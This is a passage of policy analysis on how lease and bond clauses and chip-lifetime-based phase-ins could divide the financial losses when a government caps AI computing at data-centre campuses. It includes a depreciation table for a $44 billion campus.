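Leases and bonds could state in advance who loses money if a government limits AI computing. Change-of-law clauses already divide some regulatory costs, and A&O Shearman reports that contracts now often have separate provisions for different kinds of regulation. Contracts could add a provision for compute caps that defines a cap, specifies whether rent continues, and divides the loss among the tenant, owners and lenders.

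The clause would also affect claims against the government. Arbitrators consider how much an investor knew about regulatory risk, and American courts ask what the investor reasonably expected. A bond buyer who had accepted a cap clause in return for higher interest could hardly claim that a cap was unexpected. If lenders thought there was a 2 percent chance each year of a cap that would cost them 30 percent of their money, they would want about 0.6 percentage points of extra interest for accepting the clause. On El Paso's bonds, that would be about $75 million a year.

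Few borrowers would volunteer to pay that, and law firms are recommending clauses that do the reverse. Quinn Emanuel advises investors to seek agreements in which a government promises stable rules, or compensation if the rules change. Officials competing for a campus may be tempted to sign. Refusing requires no public money, but the government might lose the campus to a neighbor that agrees.

A state could go further and require companies to give up compensation claims in return for tax breaks. Louisiana's sales tax rebate for Hyperion, for example, could be worth billions of dollars. Requiring the same waiver in exchange for a building permit would be riskier, because the Supreme Court has held that certain permit conditions must be closely connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them.

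Cap clauses wouldn't cause much of a rush to build, because they don't prohibit anything. They might cause a rush to sign contracts if the government made the clauses compulsory from a future date. Companies can sign contracts quickly, and Meta signed about $68 billion of leases in a single month. But a lease signed early to avoid the clause wouldn't exempt the campus from a later cap. The bigger limitation is that the clauses would cover only new contracts, and some existing ones will last for decades. Hyperion's bonds, for example, don't mature until 2049.

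### Limits matched to the life of chips

Because chips lose value much faster than buildings, a government could let owners keep using their existing chips but restrict replacements. The table shows how much of a new campus's $44 billion cost its investors would still have to recover, assuming chips and other IT equipment last five years, everything else lasts 20, and both lose value at a steady rate.

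| Years after opening | IT equipment | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30B | $14B | $44B |
| 1 | $24B | $13.3B | $37.3B |
| 3 | $12B | $11.9B | $23.9B |
| 5 | $0 | $10.5B | $10.5B |

Five years of notice would reduce the amount at stake by about three-quarters and protect most lenders whose loans depend on chips. CoreWeave's August 2026 loan, for instance, lasts about five years. The buildings' owners and lenders would still have $10.5 billion to recover, but they might find another use for the site or run it with fewer chips.

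A time-limited exemption works only if owners can't renew it by buying new chips. If the law gave every chip five years from the day of purchase, companies would buy as many as they could just before the rule took effect. Those purchases could be large, because companies can install chips in a finished building much faster than they can build a campus. A single end date for all chips would remove the advantage, since the owner of a chip bought in the fourth year would have only one year left to earn back its price. The government would also need records of which chips each site held when it announced the policy.

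Five years is a long time to wait if the danger comes from models that companies will train next year. A government could limit large training runs immediately and reduce the number of chips later. In the meantime, owners could still lawfully earn money from their campuses by running finished models, which would weaken their claim to compensation.
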